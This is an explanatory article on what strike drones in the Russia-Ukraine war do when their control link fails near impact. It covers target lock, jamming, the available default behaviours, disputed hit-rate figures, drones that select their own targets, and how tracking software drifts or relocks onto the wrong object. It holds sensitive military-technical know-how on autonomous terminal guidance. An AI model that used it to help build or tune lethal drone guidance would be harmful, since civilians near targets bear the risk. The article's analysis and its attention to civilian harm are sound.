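# What a Strike Drone Should Do When Its Link Is Jammed Just Before Impact

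## What is a link-loss default, and why must it be set before launch?

A link-loss default is the action a strike drone takes when it loses the connection to its operator. This has become a practical issue in the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both armies use jamming, which is radio interference that blocks a drone's connection or its satellite navigation. The connection often fails in the last seconds of an attack. Many drones now have target lock, which keeps the drone flying at an object that the operator has marked in the camera image. Nobody can call the drone off once the connection is lost, so somebody has to decide before launch whether it will fly on, blow up away from the target, fall, or steer somewhere else.

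### Thirty seconds of an attack

In a hypothetical but ordinary attack, a pilot flying a small drone at 120 kilometres an hour, about 33 metres a second, sees a truck parked by a road one kilometre ahead. Within three seconds he puts the cursor on the truck and switches on the target lock. Ten seconds after he first saw the truck, the video turns to noise and does not return. The drone still has about 670 metres to fly, which will take twenty seconds. If a minibus pulls up behind the truck in that time, the pilot will not see it, and he cannot intervene even if he suspects that something is wrong. At thirty seconds the drone hits the truck, or another object if the software has started following that instead.

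These figures are within the range that manufacturers claim. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones says its add-on homing module has a range of 500 metres against stationary targets at speeds of up to 120 kilometres an hour, Kyiv Post reported in June 2025. At top speed, a drone covers that distance in fifteen seconds. Another Ukrainian module, NORDA Dynamics' Underdog, had a range of 400 metres in its early versions and 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025, according to *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (New York Times, 2025). If the link failed right after the lock, a drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour would be without a pilot for twelve seconds at the earlier range and a minute at the later one.

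*Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, from Euromaidan Press, relays timings from the video feed of a real Ukrainian attack, which Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The signal drops out several times early in the recording, but each time it returns and the pilot keeps flying. At 56 seconds the display shows that the drone is awaiting confirmation of a target, and at 1:02 it changes from "Aim" to "Attacking". Had the link stayed down during the early losses, with no object marked, the drone would have had nothing to fly toward. A permanent loss of link would have ended the attack before the target was confirmed, but would hardly have affected it a few seconds later.

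The New York Times described a case of the second kind near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones there. A pilot with the call sign Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, a drone with more automatic functions. He locked it onto a building where his unit believed a Russian drone team was working, and released it from his control. The drone lost its signal on the way down, flew on and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the explosion harmed any soldiers.

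While the link works, the pilot can intervene until impact. In a NORDA test that the same newspaper watched, the pilot locked an unarmed drone onto a moving car and took his hands off the controls. Twice he took over at the last moment and banked away. An order to break off an attack already under way is called a wave-off, and it travels over the same link as every other order.

The pilot in the invented attack made part of the choice in flight, when he switched on the lock so that the drone would fly on. But he could choose only among behaviours programmed before launch, and the link can fail at any moment after take-off, including before the pilot has chosen anything. The final approach also leaves little time to think. *Doctrine vs Reality*, an article on the Australian Army's professional site, The Cove, points out that one FPV pilot finds the target, makes the decision and delivers the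 weapon, perhaps within seconds, and that no second trained person confirms what the target is.

### The drones and their control link

Most of these drones are first-person-view drones, or FPVs. They are small aircraft, often with four rotors, that a pilot flies using live video shown in a headset. Both sides began using them in late 2022, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a research organisation in Washington. Pilots crash them into targets, scout with them or drop munitions from them.

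A loitering munition does a similar job but is a purpose-built weapon. It can circle over an area until its operator finds a target, then dive. Ukraine has used one American model, the Switchblade, in which a special autopilot takes over for the final run, as TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine's FPV Drones* explains.

Longer-range strike drones are small aeroplanes. Some, like the American-designed Hornet, hit targets tens of kilometres behind the front, while the Shahed, which Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, can fly hundreds of kilometres. A Shahed on a programmed route needs no link to an operator, but that is changing. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones guided live to hit cars and troops* (2026), Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat spoke of recorded cases of operators steering Shaheds towards cars or mobile air-defence teams.

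The control link carries video to the operator and commands to the drone, over radio, a satellite terminal or a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. The jammer is often on the targeted vehicle, so interference is strongest where the attack ends. The link can also fail without jamming. Radio control of an FPV needs a clear line of sight, and TWZ describes video that turns patchy or cuts out just before impact, as the drone descends among terrain and ground clutter. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that the Hornet's antenna can lose its satellites in a steep dive. A fibre-optic drone is useless once something cuts its cable. The terminal phase, from the final approach to impact, is therefore a bad time to rely on a link, even without jamming.

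### Continue, self-destruct, drop, divert

Four defaults cover most of what a drone could do at that point.

A drone set to *continue* flies on to the locked target and detonates there. Makers advertise this behaviour. TAF Drones, for example, promised that its homing function "takes control when communication is lost and guides the drone to strike". TWZ distinguishes it from a cruder behaviour, in which the autopilot merely holds the last heading. That may work against a parked tank, but if the target moves, the drone will fly to its old position. The two behaviours can look alike from outside, and TWZ could not tell which one the early Ukrainian footage showed.

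To *self-destruct* is to detonate the warhead away from the target. The LITAVR, a Ukrainian interceptor that attacks other drones, has a similar feature. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* quotes the outlet Defender Media as explaining that the pilot can detonate the interceptor by remote control after the lock. That command needs a working link, so it differs from a self-destruct default, which the loss of the link would have to trigger.

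A drone that *drops* ends its powered flight and falls, with the warhead either live or disarmed. If the warhead is still live on the ground, it endangers whoever finds it. Jamming was making drones drop, mostly unplanned, long before anyone discussed defaults. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes interference that had made countless drones on both sides fall out of the sky.

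The last default is to *divert*, which means steering to a place chosen beforehand as less dangerous. Other unmanned aircraft do something similar. When the link fails, they follow pre-programmed contingency procedures until it returns or the flight ends safely, according to *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a George Mason University project with the American research organisation MITRE. Public accounts of the war do not seem to describe any strike drone that diverts, so any estimate of how well diverting would work for these weapons has to allow for the idea being borrowed from other aircraft.

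It is less obvious who chooses the default. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Ukrainian industry sells much of the homing software in standalone modules that fit many kinds of drone. One company may build the aircraft and another the module, while a military unit joins the two and a pilot decides when to switch on the lock. Each of them determines part of what the drone does after the link fails, and quite possibly none of them has looked at the whole.

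### Why there is no obvious safe state

Safety engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition that a system can enter after a fault and in which the risk is acceptably low. A lift enters one when its power fails. An electric current normally holds the brake open against springs, so when the current stops, the springs close the brake and hold the car in place. Many trains work on the same principle. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe puts them on, and on some locomotives they also come on if the driver lets go of a handle. Passengers may be stuck in the dark for an hour, but they are in little danger.

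The lift has a safe default because standing still is harmless and its designers knew where it would be standing. Neither is true of an armed drone in the air. If its motors stop, it falls with its explosives onto whatever is below. A drone with rotors can hover, but only until the battery runs down, and one with fixed wings cannot hover at all. If it lands, it leaves a munition on the ground. If it returns, it carries its warhead over its own side's troops and towards its own crew, possibly with satellite navigation jammed as well. If it self-destructs, it throws fragments around a point that nobody has looked at. If it continues, it strikes on the basis of a picture that may be twenty seconds old.

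Whether a safe state exists depends on what lies under and around the drone when the link fails. Almost any of the options would do over an empty field, but perhaps none would over a village street. Whoever sets the default has to do so without knowing what will be there.

Like a strike drone, an airliner cannot simply stop in mid-flight, so its designers duplicate the engines and controls until no single failure is likely to bring it down. Larger military drones get some of the same care. NATO's *STANAG 4671*, an airworthiness standard for unmanned aircraft, has a separate subpart for the command and control data link, as it does for structure and powerplant. But such aircraft normally have somewhere to land, while a cheap one-way drone has little room for spare equipment and normally ends its flight by exploding.

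### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

The term "fail-safe" has two uses for a drone that loses its link, and they can require opposite behavior.

In engineering, a fail-safe design responds to a failure in a way that causes little or no harm to people, other equipment or the surroundings. The lift brake is fail-safe in this sense, even if it stops passengers from reaching their floor. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses the word differently, for a function that protects the attack. The paper sorts military AI into types so that critics can say which system they mean. One type is a weapon with autonomous functions in reserve in case communications fail, and the paper describes this autonomy as "a fail-safe to ensure missions may still be accomplished" under electronic warfare.

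Suppose an army's contract requires its drones to fail safe on loss of link. One supplier delivers a drone that disarms itself and drops, while another delivers one that continues the attack. Both suppliers could claim to have met the requirement, and the army might discover the difference only when someone is standing next to the target. Engineers have a more precise term for the second drone, *fail-operational*, which means that the system keeps working after a fault.

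Wood and colleagues do consider more than the mission. They expect limits on how much autonomy such a weapon has and when it takes over, and they see it as a way for people to plan for contingencies in line with ethics and international law. The two senses of "fail-safe" can also support the same action. If the locked target is a tank in open country and the drone is passing over houses, flying on may be safest for bystanders. But designers would have to show that for each case, and the word "fail-safe" tends to hide the need to do so.

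### One marked object, or a choice among several

Everything so far assumes that a person picked one particular object before the link failed. The software then only has to keep that object in view and steer towards it. The Institute for the Study of War, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, describes this function as memorising an image of a target, locking onto it, and staying locked on if the target moves.

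Other software chooses among objects. Wood and colleagues distinguish weapons that make the final selection themselves, within limits people have set, from those that become autonomous only when the link is lost. The strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men, appears to have involved the first kind. According to Ukrainian investigators cited in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a site such as a petrol station, and on the approach its software picked the final target, for instance propane tanks, from the kinds of object it had been trained to recognise. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and the published photographs show wreckage from drones other than the one used in this strike. The investigators also said that these drones had no antenna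 to contact an operator. If so, they had no link to lose, and whoever prepared them had settled all their behaviour before launch.

Some systems fall between these two cases. A Ukrainian pilot, Mex, told Pavlov and Hunder that his guidance system has a memory of cars and motorcycles, and that if he sets a point while still two or three kilometres from a car, the system will adjust to the car. His mark then only partly determines the target, and the software determines the rest. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer said that AI tools and the operator both select targets. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described more autonomy, with an operator guiding a drone to an area and the drone searching for its target alone after losing contact. He warned that an error on a long flight of that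 kind could threaten civilians or friendly forces.

A drone that searches for a new target after losing its link is not continuing in the sense defined above, because no person marked the target it hits. Whether the law treats the two cases differently is a separate question, but whoever sets the default to "continue" must specify whether the drone may only attack the marked target or may also search for a new one.

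### When nobody has set a rule

Even if a unit has no policy for link loss, its drones will still do something when the link fails, because they are in the air and moving. In June 2025 a Russian Molniya-2 strike drone crashed, reportedly after a Ukrainian drone had jammed it from the air. The footage, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian jamming drone downs Russian Molniya-2 without a shot (video)*, doesn't show whether anyone had planned for the drone to come down that way, but the danger to people below may be much the same either way.

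If nobody sets a default before launch, the outcome depends on the autopilot's factory settings and on the drone's speed, its height and the wind. A drone with rotors comes down fairly close to where its motors stop, while one with wings may glide some distance. The George Mason project found a milder version of this problem among unmanned aircraft in general. Makers and operators used different procedures after losing the link, which made the aircraft harder for air traffic controllers to predict. A strike drone is also carrying a warhead, and its crew may learn what the default was only by watching where it lands.

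## Why did Ukraine and Russia let drones finish attacks after jamming?

Ukraine and Russia did this mainly because jamming was making their drones miss, and software could save an attack when the drone had already flown most of the way to its target. Hills also blocked the signal, skilled pilots were scarce, and both armies wanted one person to run several drones at once. Both had target lock in combat by early 2024, but it seems to have become common only in 2026. Its effect on the hit rate is less certain than the usual figures suggest.

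### The first locks

Jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment, but by autumn 2024 ordinary vehicles and trenches had them too, according to *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report reprinted in The Christian Science Monitor. A drone that flew into the interference lost contact with its pilot and usually missed.

Both countries had started working on a remedy by mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Russia began with the Lancet-3, a loitering munition that received machine vision, software that recognises an image and follows it, in the second half of 2023, though the target lock sometimes failed in combat. Small FPVs came next. On 6 January 2024 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, said he had intercepted video from a Russian FPV that could lock onto targets automatically.

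Ukraine's version appeared in March. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine begins using FPV drones with post-target-lock autonomous homing* describes footage from two mechanised brigades, in which a drone locks on to a target and hits it even though Russian jamming cuts the drone's link. Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer fundraiser, published the video while collecting 50 million hryvnias (about $1.2 million) for more than 1,300 such drones, about $900 each. He said the technology needed more work and the government would buy it once it was mature. The video is evidence that the function worked in combat, but not of how often, because a fundraiser has little reason to publish the misses.

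In the summer of 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company blamed slow progress on weak guidance algorithms, the Institute for the Study of War reports. The executive also said that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than near the target, so a drone could lose its link soon after launch. Target lock could not solve this problem, because the pilot would not yet have seen anything to mark.

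### Fibre-optic cable as the rival answer

The other way to defeat jamming was to stop using radio. In early 2024 Ukrainian forces found a Russian FPV drone carrying a coil of thin optical fibre ten kilometres long. Jammers don't affect a signal inside a cable, and the picture stays clear in the final dive. Anti-tank missiles had already trailed wires for decades. According to Euromaidan Press, somebody had proposed fibre-optic drones at a Ukrainian defence ministry hackathon that January, but nobody pursued the idea because the fibre was fragile.

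Russian developers worked on fibre-optic cable and machine vision in parallel, probably so that they would not have to wait for the software. From mid-2024, fibre-optic drones were causing Ukrainian troops serious trouble. A year later, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine was still trying to catch up with Russian production.

Cable has drawbacks besides its fragility. The length of the coil limits the drone's range, and its weight leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. Each drone also needs its own pilot for the whole flight. But as long as the cable holds, that pilot can see the target until impact and can still order a wave-off. Target lock gives up both of those abilities, but it allows more range and frees the pilot for other work. A fibre-optic drone still needs a link-loss default because cables break, but it should need it less often.

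In the spring of 2025, cable seemed to be working better than machine vision against jamming at the front. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years told an interviewer that the technology was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on tactical drones. Crews struggled to fly quadcopters close enough to a target, the cameras could not recognise one at 500 metres, and moving targets caused trouble. However, the manufacturer said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances. A ten-kilometre cable is least useful for these drones, and target lock spread among them the following year.

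### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones smuggled close to them in lorries. Ukraine says the operation, called Spiderweb, hit 41 aircraft. It also says that when some of the drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected a target. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, repeats these claims in its summary of an August 2026 article in Business Insider.

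People often cite Spiderweb as an early case of drones finishing an attack alone. As described, the drones followed a route and armed themselves when they detected an aircraft. This is not quite target lock, because an operator did not need to have marked the aircraft. The difference may matter little on a military airfield, where large aircraft stand still and few civilians are about, but it would matter a great deal on a public road. UNIAN's account does not include how many drones lost their signal or how many of those hit anything, so the operation provides little evidence of reliability.

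### The Hornet and the add-on modules

By November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of AI targeting systems, and Pavlov and Hunder reported that some were installed in thousands of drones. Mex, the pilot whose guidance system adjusts to nearby cars, told them about a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank, which he said would have been impossible without that system. People in the industry conceded that the software often needed improvement and that its performance depended on battlefield conditions.

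Ukraine brought the function into a large campaign with the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone with a wingspan of about two metres. Outside estimates put its price at $5,000 to $12,000, according to Euromaidan Press. The basic version flies about 50 kilometres. An officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov told TWZ that units modified the drone themselves, tested it in early winter and began using it in combat in January or February 2026. The modified drones could reach up to 250 kilometres, and the units used them to hunt supply trucks on the roads behind the Russian front.

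Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* reports that more Ukrainian units were choosing drones like the Hornet because jamming could interrupt the signals that controlled piloted drones. It also cites the analysis group Tochnyi, which counted at least 288 Ukrainian mid-range strikes in March 2026, more than twice as many as in February, and another 99 in the first ten days of April. These figures cover every type of drone, including the FP-1 and FP-2, which pilots fly directly. The number of strikes by Hornets is unknown.

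Cable could not reach that far, so most crews flew by satellite, using Starlink terminals. This gave them only temporary relief from jamming. By July 2026 Russia was also trying to jam Starlink, which was reputed to be largely immune. Beskrestnov, by then advising Ukraine's defence ministry, said that a new Russian system could destabilise the connection over about 20 square kilometres, and that Ukraine had detected about ten such systems. One Ukrainian regiment helped to attack two of them, according to *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones*, another Reuters report, published by Hindustan Times.

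Other Ukrainian units added target lock to drones they already had. One module they could use was the TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law.

Designers can make a drone with such software abandon an attack when its link fails. UNIAN also describes the Blaze, an interceptor from the Latvian company Origin Robotics. The Blaze can lock onto an aerial target and steer towards it by itself, while a person confirms whether to attack. If its link breaks, it self-destructs. Origin Robotics wanted autonomy so that a small army could do more with few people, but it chose not to let the drone finish an attack alone. That choice might not suit a drone that attacks trucks, because an interceptor works in the air and often over its own side's territory.

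### Russian drones without a control link

Russia has also tried removing the operator from the attack altogether. The V2U, a small Russian strike drone, has been in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. In May 2025, a Ukrainian specialist said Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day, apparently V2Us, in test groups of two to six. They reportedly chose their own targets, with no operator to approve the strike. Gwara Media reports that V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

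The Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia makes in large numbers, shows the change most clearly. The one that crashed in June 2025 had apparently lost its link because of an airborne jammer. A year later, Ukrainian investigators were finding Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia that had a camera and a small commercial computer but no antenna for contacting an operator. The one that killed three people on 6 July 2026 flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). On the way to the petrol station, it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

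A drone that simply flies to programmed coordinates could also lack an antenna. The software, which the Russians had not encrypted, is stronger evidence. Investigators say they found terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object the drone should attack. Only the Ukrainian side has examined that code, although the manufacturer confirmed the model of the computers shown in the press photographs. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

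Russia has worked on better links for its long-range drones and, at the same time, on making the drones independent of those links. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes long-range attack drones with cameras and mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals to others. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, can navigate by stored images of the ground when jamming blocks satellite navigation.

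On 2 December 2026, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs. They killed nine people, injured 47 and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy. Beskrestnov, now a presidential adviser, said that the city's defences were jamming satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones were relying on their own guidance and hitting the capital more or less at random. He said that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out, but he thought Russia had used a different procedure that day. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports his account but cites no evidence from wreckage or software, and drones that were simply lost might have left a similar pattern of damage. If he is right, the jamming did not stop the attack, and it left people in Kyiv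 exposed to strikes on whatever targets the drones' software found.

### How much does terminal guidance improve the hit rate?

Three sets of figures come up repeatedly, and none of them is a controlled measurement.

| Who supplied the figure | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis | Does the source sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Ukrainian official, July 2024 (The Christian Science Monitor) | 30–50% for most FPV units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a prediction | No sample given | Not as far as is known |
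| Officials and manufacturers interviewed by CSIS | About 10–20% | About 70–80% | Dozens of interviews; the summary gives no number of flights | Some interviewees do |
| NORDA Dynamics, autumn 2024 (The Christian Science Monitor) | None | No rate: three tanks "definitely destroyed" and many strikes on logistics | The company's own knowledge of its customers' strikes | Yes |

The official's 80% matches the upper figure from CSIS, but it was a forecast, and the two sources start from different baselines. Going from the official's 30–50% to 80% would multiply the hit rate by about two, while going from CSIS's 10–20% to 70–80% would multiply it by 3.5 to 8. CSIS says strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits only a baseline of about 20%, the top of its range.

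CSIS adds that crews now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This matches its percentages, since a 12% hit rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75% rate means between one and two. But both sets of figures may well come from the same interviews, in which case one does not confirm the other. CSIS also uses a looser standard than a direct hit, because its interviewees expected the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point on the target. That may be accurate enough against a fuel depot, but a hit rate measured this way is a poor guide to the danger for somebody standing nearby.

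It is also unclear which flights the 70–80% figure covers. A pilot can switch on target lock only when the drone is close enough to see the target, so drones that jamming brings down earlier never use it. If half of all drones got close enough to lock on and three quarters of those hit, the hit rate would be 75% for locked drones but 37.5% for all drones launched. The Ukrainian developer's complaint about quadcopters suggests the difference could be large.

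Good data would be hard to collect in any case. Dmytro Vovchuk, NORDA's chief operating officer, said that crews could not always confirm strikes visually because jamming was so heavy around valuable targets. When a drone continues without a link, nobody sees its last seconds unless another drone is watching. The claim that these systems help is still fairly credible, because a drone that keeps steering ought to do better than one that doesn't, and armies have kept buying them. How much they help is much less certain.

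### How many drones have it?

The most recent figure for the share of drones that are AI-enhanced is from 2024. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones of all kinds that the country built. NORDA's sales suggest a similar share. By autumn 2024 it had sold more than 15,000 units of its targeting software, equal to just under 0.4% of the four million drones Ukraine said it could produce a year. The two percentages can't be added together because CSIS may have counted some drones that use NORDA's software, and because the second percentage is based on production capacity rather than actual production.

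The only evidence for 2025 and 2026 is descriptive. Reuters reported "dozens" of systems in November 2025. On the generous assumption that this meant thirty systems, each in 5,000 drones, the total would be 150,000, or less than 4% of four million. By the summer of 2026 observers were using stronger language, as in the newsletter headline *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Trench Art, 2026). The share has almost certainly grown since 2024, but nobody seems to have published a new count. The visible growth is among mid-range drones, whose strikes often appear on video, and a large majority of drones could still be cheap FPVs with no target lock.

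### Do people still choose the targets?

Business Insider's August 2026 article relied mainly on Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who analyses combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment. He called target lock very useful. He said that people still chose the targets and that every system then deployed on the battlefield kept a human in the control loop to a considerable extent. Business Insider made the slightly more cautious claim that this was true of most Ukrainian systems.

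The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that neither side was using drones with AI or machine learning at scale. It distinguished target lock, a limited function that still needed a person to identify the target, from full AI, which would select targets independently. Fourteen months later, Meduza reported that machine vision was in use at scale, but only in the final stage of an attack and only after an operator had chosen the target. The change was more in how widely the technology was used than in what it did. The institute's finding is probably out of date for target lock. It has held up better for drones that select their own targets, although Russia's V2U and Molniya attacks had gone beyond isolated trials by the summer of 2026.

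Zhluktenko's description also oversimplifies Ukraine's practice, if it includes experiments. The Azov officer told TWZ that software could handle the Hornet's whole attack, from recognising a target to striking it, and that a person made the final decision because corps policy required it. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that drones in one test had full authority to select and kill targets, but Kyiv has not confirmed this.

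Small Wars Journal (2026), which discusses Kokhanovskyy's claim, says that Ukraine officially prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of intercepting a target. This seems to conflict with the defence ministry's praise for the LITAVR interceptor, whose operator controls only the speed in the terminal phase while the rest is automatic. The ban may cover choosing a target but not steering towards it. Either way, a person stays in the decision on a drone like the Hornet mostly because of policy, which a unit under pressure can change faster than its equipment.

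### Four reasons, with different consequences

Almost everyone gives jamming as the first reason. Trench Art recalls that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024, came away disillusioned and described standard FPVs as "highly susceptible" to it. The Azov officer thought jamming mattered less, at least far behind the front. He put electronic warfare at about 10% of Russia's effort against drones, alongside interceptors, hundreds of people with shotguns, and nets, which can stop a drone even if it has locked onto its target.

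Terrain and weather also cut the link, even without jamming. According to Trench Art, the Hornet's software can complete a strike after either has interrupted contact. Crews can often predict these interruptions. If a pilot knows that the video will cut out behind a ridge for the last five seconds, the link-loss default is how the flight will normally end, so it deserves as much thought as the choice of target.

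Lack of pilot skill is a problem even when the link is perfect. The Ukrainian official's figures put new pilots' hit rate at a third of the typical rate or less. CSIS found that software that does the steering has cut training on some systems from many hours of flying to between half an hour and a day. This lets more people become pilots, but the software replaces only steering skill. A beginner with a target lock still has to judge whether the truck in the picture is military, and may have had very little practice at it.

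The fourth reason is that one operator can handle several drones. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and the Azov officer said that AI let his unit launch several drones at the same time. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a source in Russia's defence industry told the state news agency TASS that Russian forces had tested technology for controlling several FPVs at once. Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told Business Insider that it expected "practically autonomous" operations within twelve months, though its interest in selling its products may bias that forecast.

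Fibre-optic cable deals with the first two reasons but not the other two, so demand for target lock would probably continue even if the link could not be jammed. The fourth reason also makes the wave-off less reliable. An operator with five drones in the air can watch only one video feed closely, so if a child walks up to another drone's target, nobody may notice in time, even if the link is working.

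## What happens between target lock and impact, and how does a lock fail?

After an operator marks an object, software compares each new camera image with the marked object and steers the drone towards the best match. It does this whether or not the control link is working. The lock fails when the best match is something else, or when nothing in the image matches well enough. Some drones may then lock onto another object and could hit something that no person chose.

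### From mark to impact

The drone first has to get close enough for its camera to show the target clearly. The article *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which relies largely on Russian examinations of wreckage, gives an average distance of 300 to 500 metres for the Hornet. The Hornet cruises at 100 to 120 kilometres an hour and can reach 200 in a dive, so the time from lock to impact would be roughly five to eighteen seconds.

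When the operator marks the target, the software stores a description of that part of the picture. VPK.name's *«Украина лидирует в гонке с ИИ»*, a Russian retelling of a report by the British outlet Forces News, calls this description a digital "fingerprint" of the object's outline, colour and texture. The software looks for the fingerprint in every new frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. If a stationary object stays centred, the drone is flying towards it. Against a moving target, the drone also has to allow for where the target is going. This second-hand summary is weak evidence of how well any particular drone does this, but the basic steps match what Ukrainian users describe.

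When the link drops, nothing on board has to change, because the software was already steering. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that makers present most of them as having an operator who authorises each strike and can abort it if conditions change. Without the link, the operator can no longer abort the strike.

### Following, recognising and searching again

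The simplest tracking software follows a patch of the image that the operator has marked. It has no information about what the patch shows, so it follows a truck, a window or a heap of gravel in the same way. This ties the drone closely to the operator's choice as long as the patch looks roughly the same.

Other software recognises classes of object. Developers train it on many pictures of, say, vehicles, and it then marks anything in a new picture that resembles them. The Hornet has such software. UNITED24 Media, citing the German newspaper BILD, reports that the system identifies, classifies and ranks objects before an operator approves some of them. In *Знайшов*, Мартищенко's report for Radio Svoboda, a speaker praises AI that can put a square around a target a kilometre away that a person may not even see. An operator who approves such a square relies on the software's label as well as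 his own eyes.

Recognising the target's class can make a lock more reliable, because a truck stays in the same class when it turns and shows a different side. But if several trucks are in view, the software also has to use position, movement or appearance to distinguish the one the operator approved. Some classes are also broad enough to include civilian vehicles. The guidance system that the pilot Mex described to Pavlov and Hunder, for example, had cars and motorcycles in its memory.

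Searching again is the software's most important function after link loss. If it loses the match, it can widen its search from the last known position to the whole picture and accept the best candidate it finds. When a truck drives under a bridge, this may recover the same truck on the other side. But if the truck turns into a yard while hidden and a farmer's truck comes out instead, the same search could send the drone into the farmer's truck. With a working link, the operator might notice the tracking square jump to another vehicle and wave the drone off. Without one, the software has in effect chosen a new target, and a witness on the ground could not tell this from an ordinary attack.

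Designers can limit the search by requiring a closer resemblance, a smaller search area or a shorter search time, but each limit also makes the drone more likely to miss the right target. In an invented example, the target disappears briefly on each of 100 flights, and the best match afterwards is the right vehicle 80 times and a different one 20 times. A drone that accepts every match would attack 20 wrong vehicles. A stricter rule might accept 60 of the right matches and 4 of the wrong ones, leaving 36 drones in the air with no target. Any real system has to make the same trade-off, and somebody has to decide what the drones without a target do next.

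### Why the link drops

A drone's receiver can detect that usable commands have stopped arriving, but it usually cannot detect the cause. A jammer, a ridge, bad weather or the drone's own movement can all interrupt them. Some radios could be used to make a reasonable guess, because a jammer adds noise while a hill weakens the signal, but both can happen together near a target. Public accounts do not seem to describe any strike drone that behaves differently depending on the cause.

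Zhluktenko's example is the Hornet, whose satellite link can break in a steep dive or an aggressive manoeuvre, according to UNIAN. Since the Hornet attacks by diving, it can lose its link in a normal attack without any jamming. The link-loss default therefore applies in ordinary flight as well as under jamming.

The link also doesn't always fail all at once. A Russian drone instructor with the call sign Solovey explained in RIA Novosti's *Инструктор БПС объяснил, как дрон поражает цель при потере сигнала* (2026) that interference fills an analogue picture with noise while the transmission continues, but freezes a digital one. He said pilots without AI guidance keep the drone on course from memory until the picture returns. This can work only if their commands are still arriving, so the two directions of the link must sometimes fail separately. A pilot with a frozen picture might still be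 able to order a wave-off, but he couldn't see whether one was needed. If only the commands fail, he could see somebody walk up to the target and be unable to stop the attack.

Many losses are also short, like those in the intercepted Ukrainian video that Euromaidan Press described. A drone set to continue does the same thing whether the loss is brief or permanent. A drone set to self-destruct or drop has to wait before treating the link as gone, or it will abandon attacks that a pilot could have finished or called off. In a dive at 200 kilometres an hour, each second of waiting takes the drone about 56 metres closer to the target.

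### How the software loses its target

The final lock and guidance are harder to automate when the view is poor or changes quickly. Bohdan Sas, president of the Ukrainian company Buntar Aerospace, called them "relatively easy" to automate, according to UNIAN, and he may well be right when the target is a truck standing alone in daylight.

A distant target covers very few pixels in the drone's camera image. Suppose a camera has a 90-degree field of view and a picture 1,000 pixels wide. A seven-metre truck, seen from the side near the centre of the picture, would be about seven pixels long at 500 metres and about seventy at 50 metres. This may help explain why a Ukrainian manufacturer complained in 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

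As the target grows in the image, it also causes *drift*, in which the lock slides gradually from the target to the background. A picture of a truck stored at 500 metres will not match the same truck at 50, so the software has to update the picture during the approach. If an update includes a little of the road or hedge beside the truck, the software will look for truck and background together in the next frames. The errors can accumulate until it is following the hedge. This can happen while the truck is still in view, and the software may report a good match throughout.

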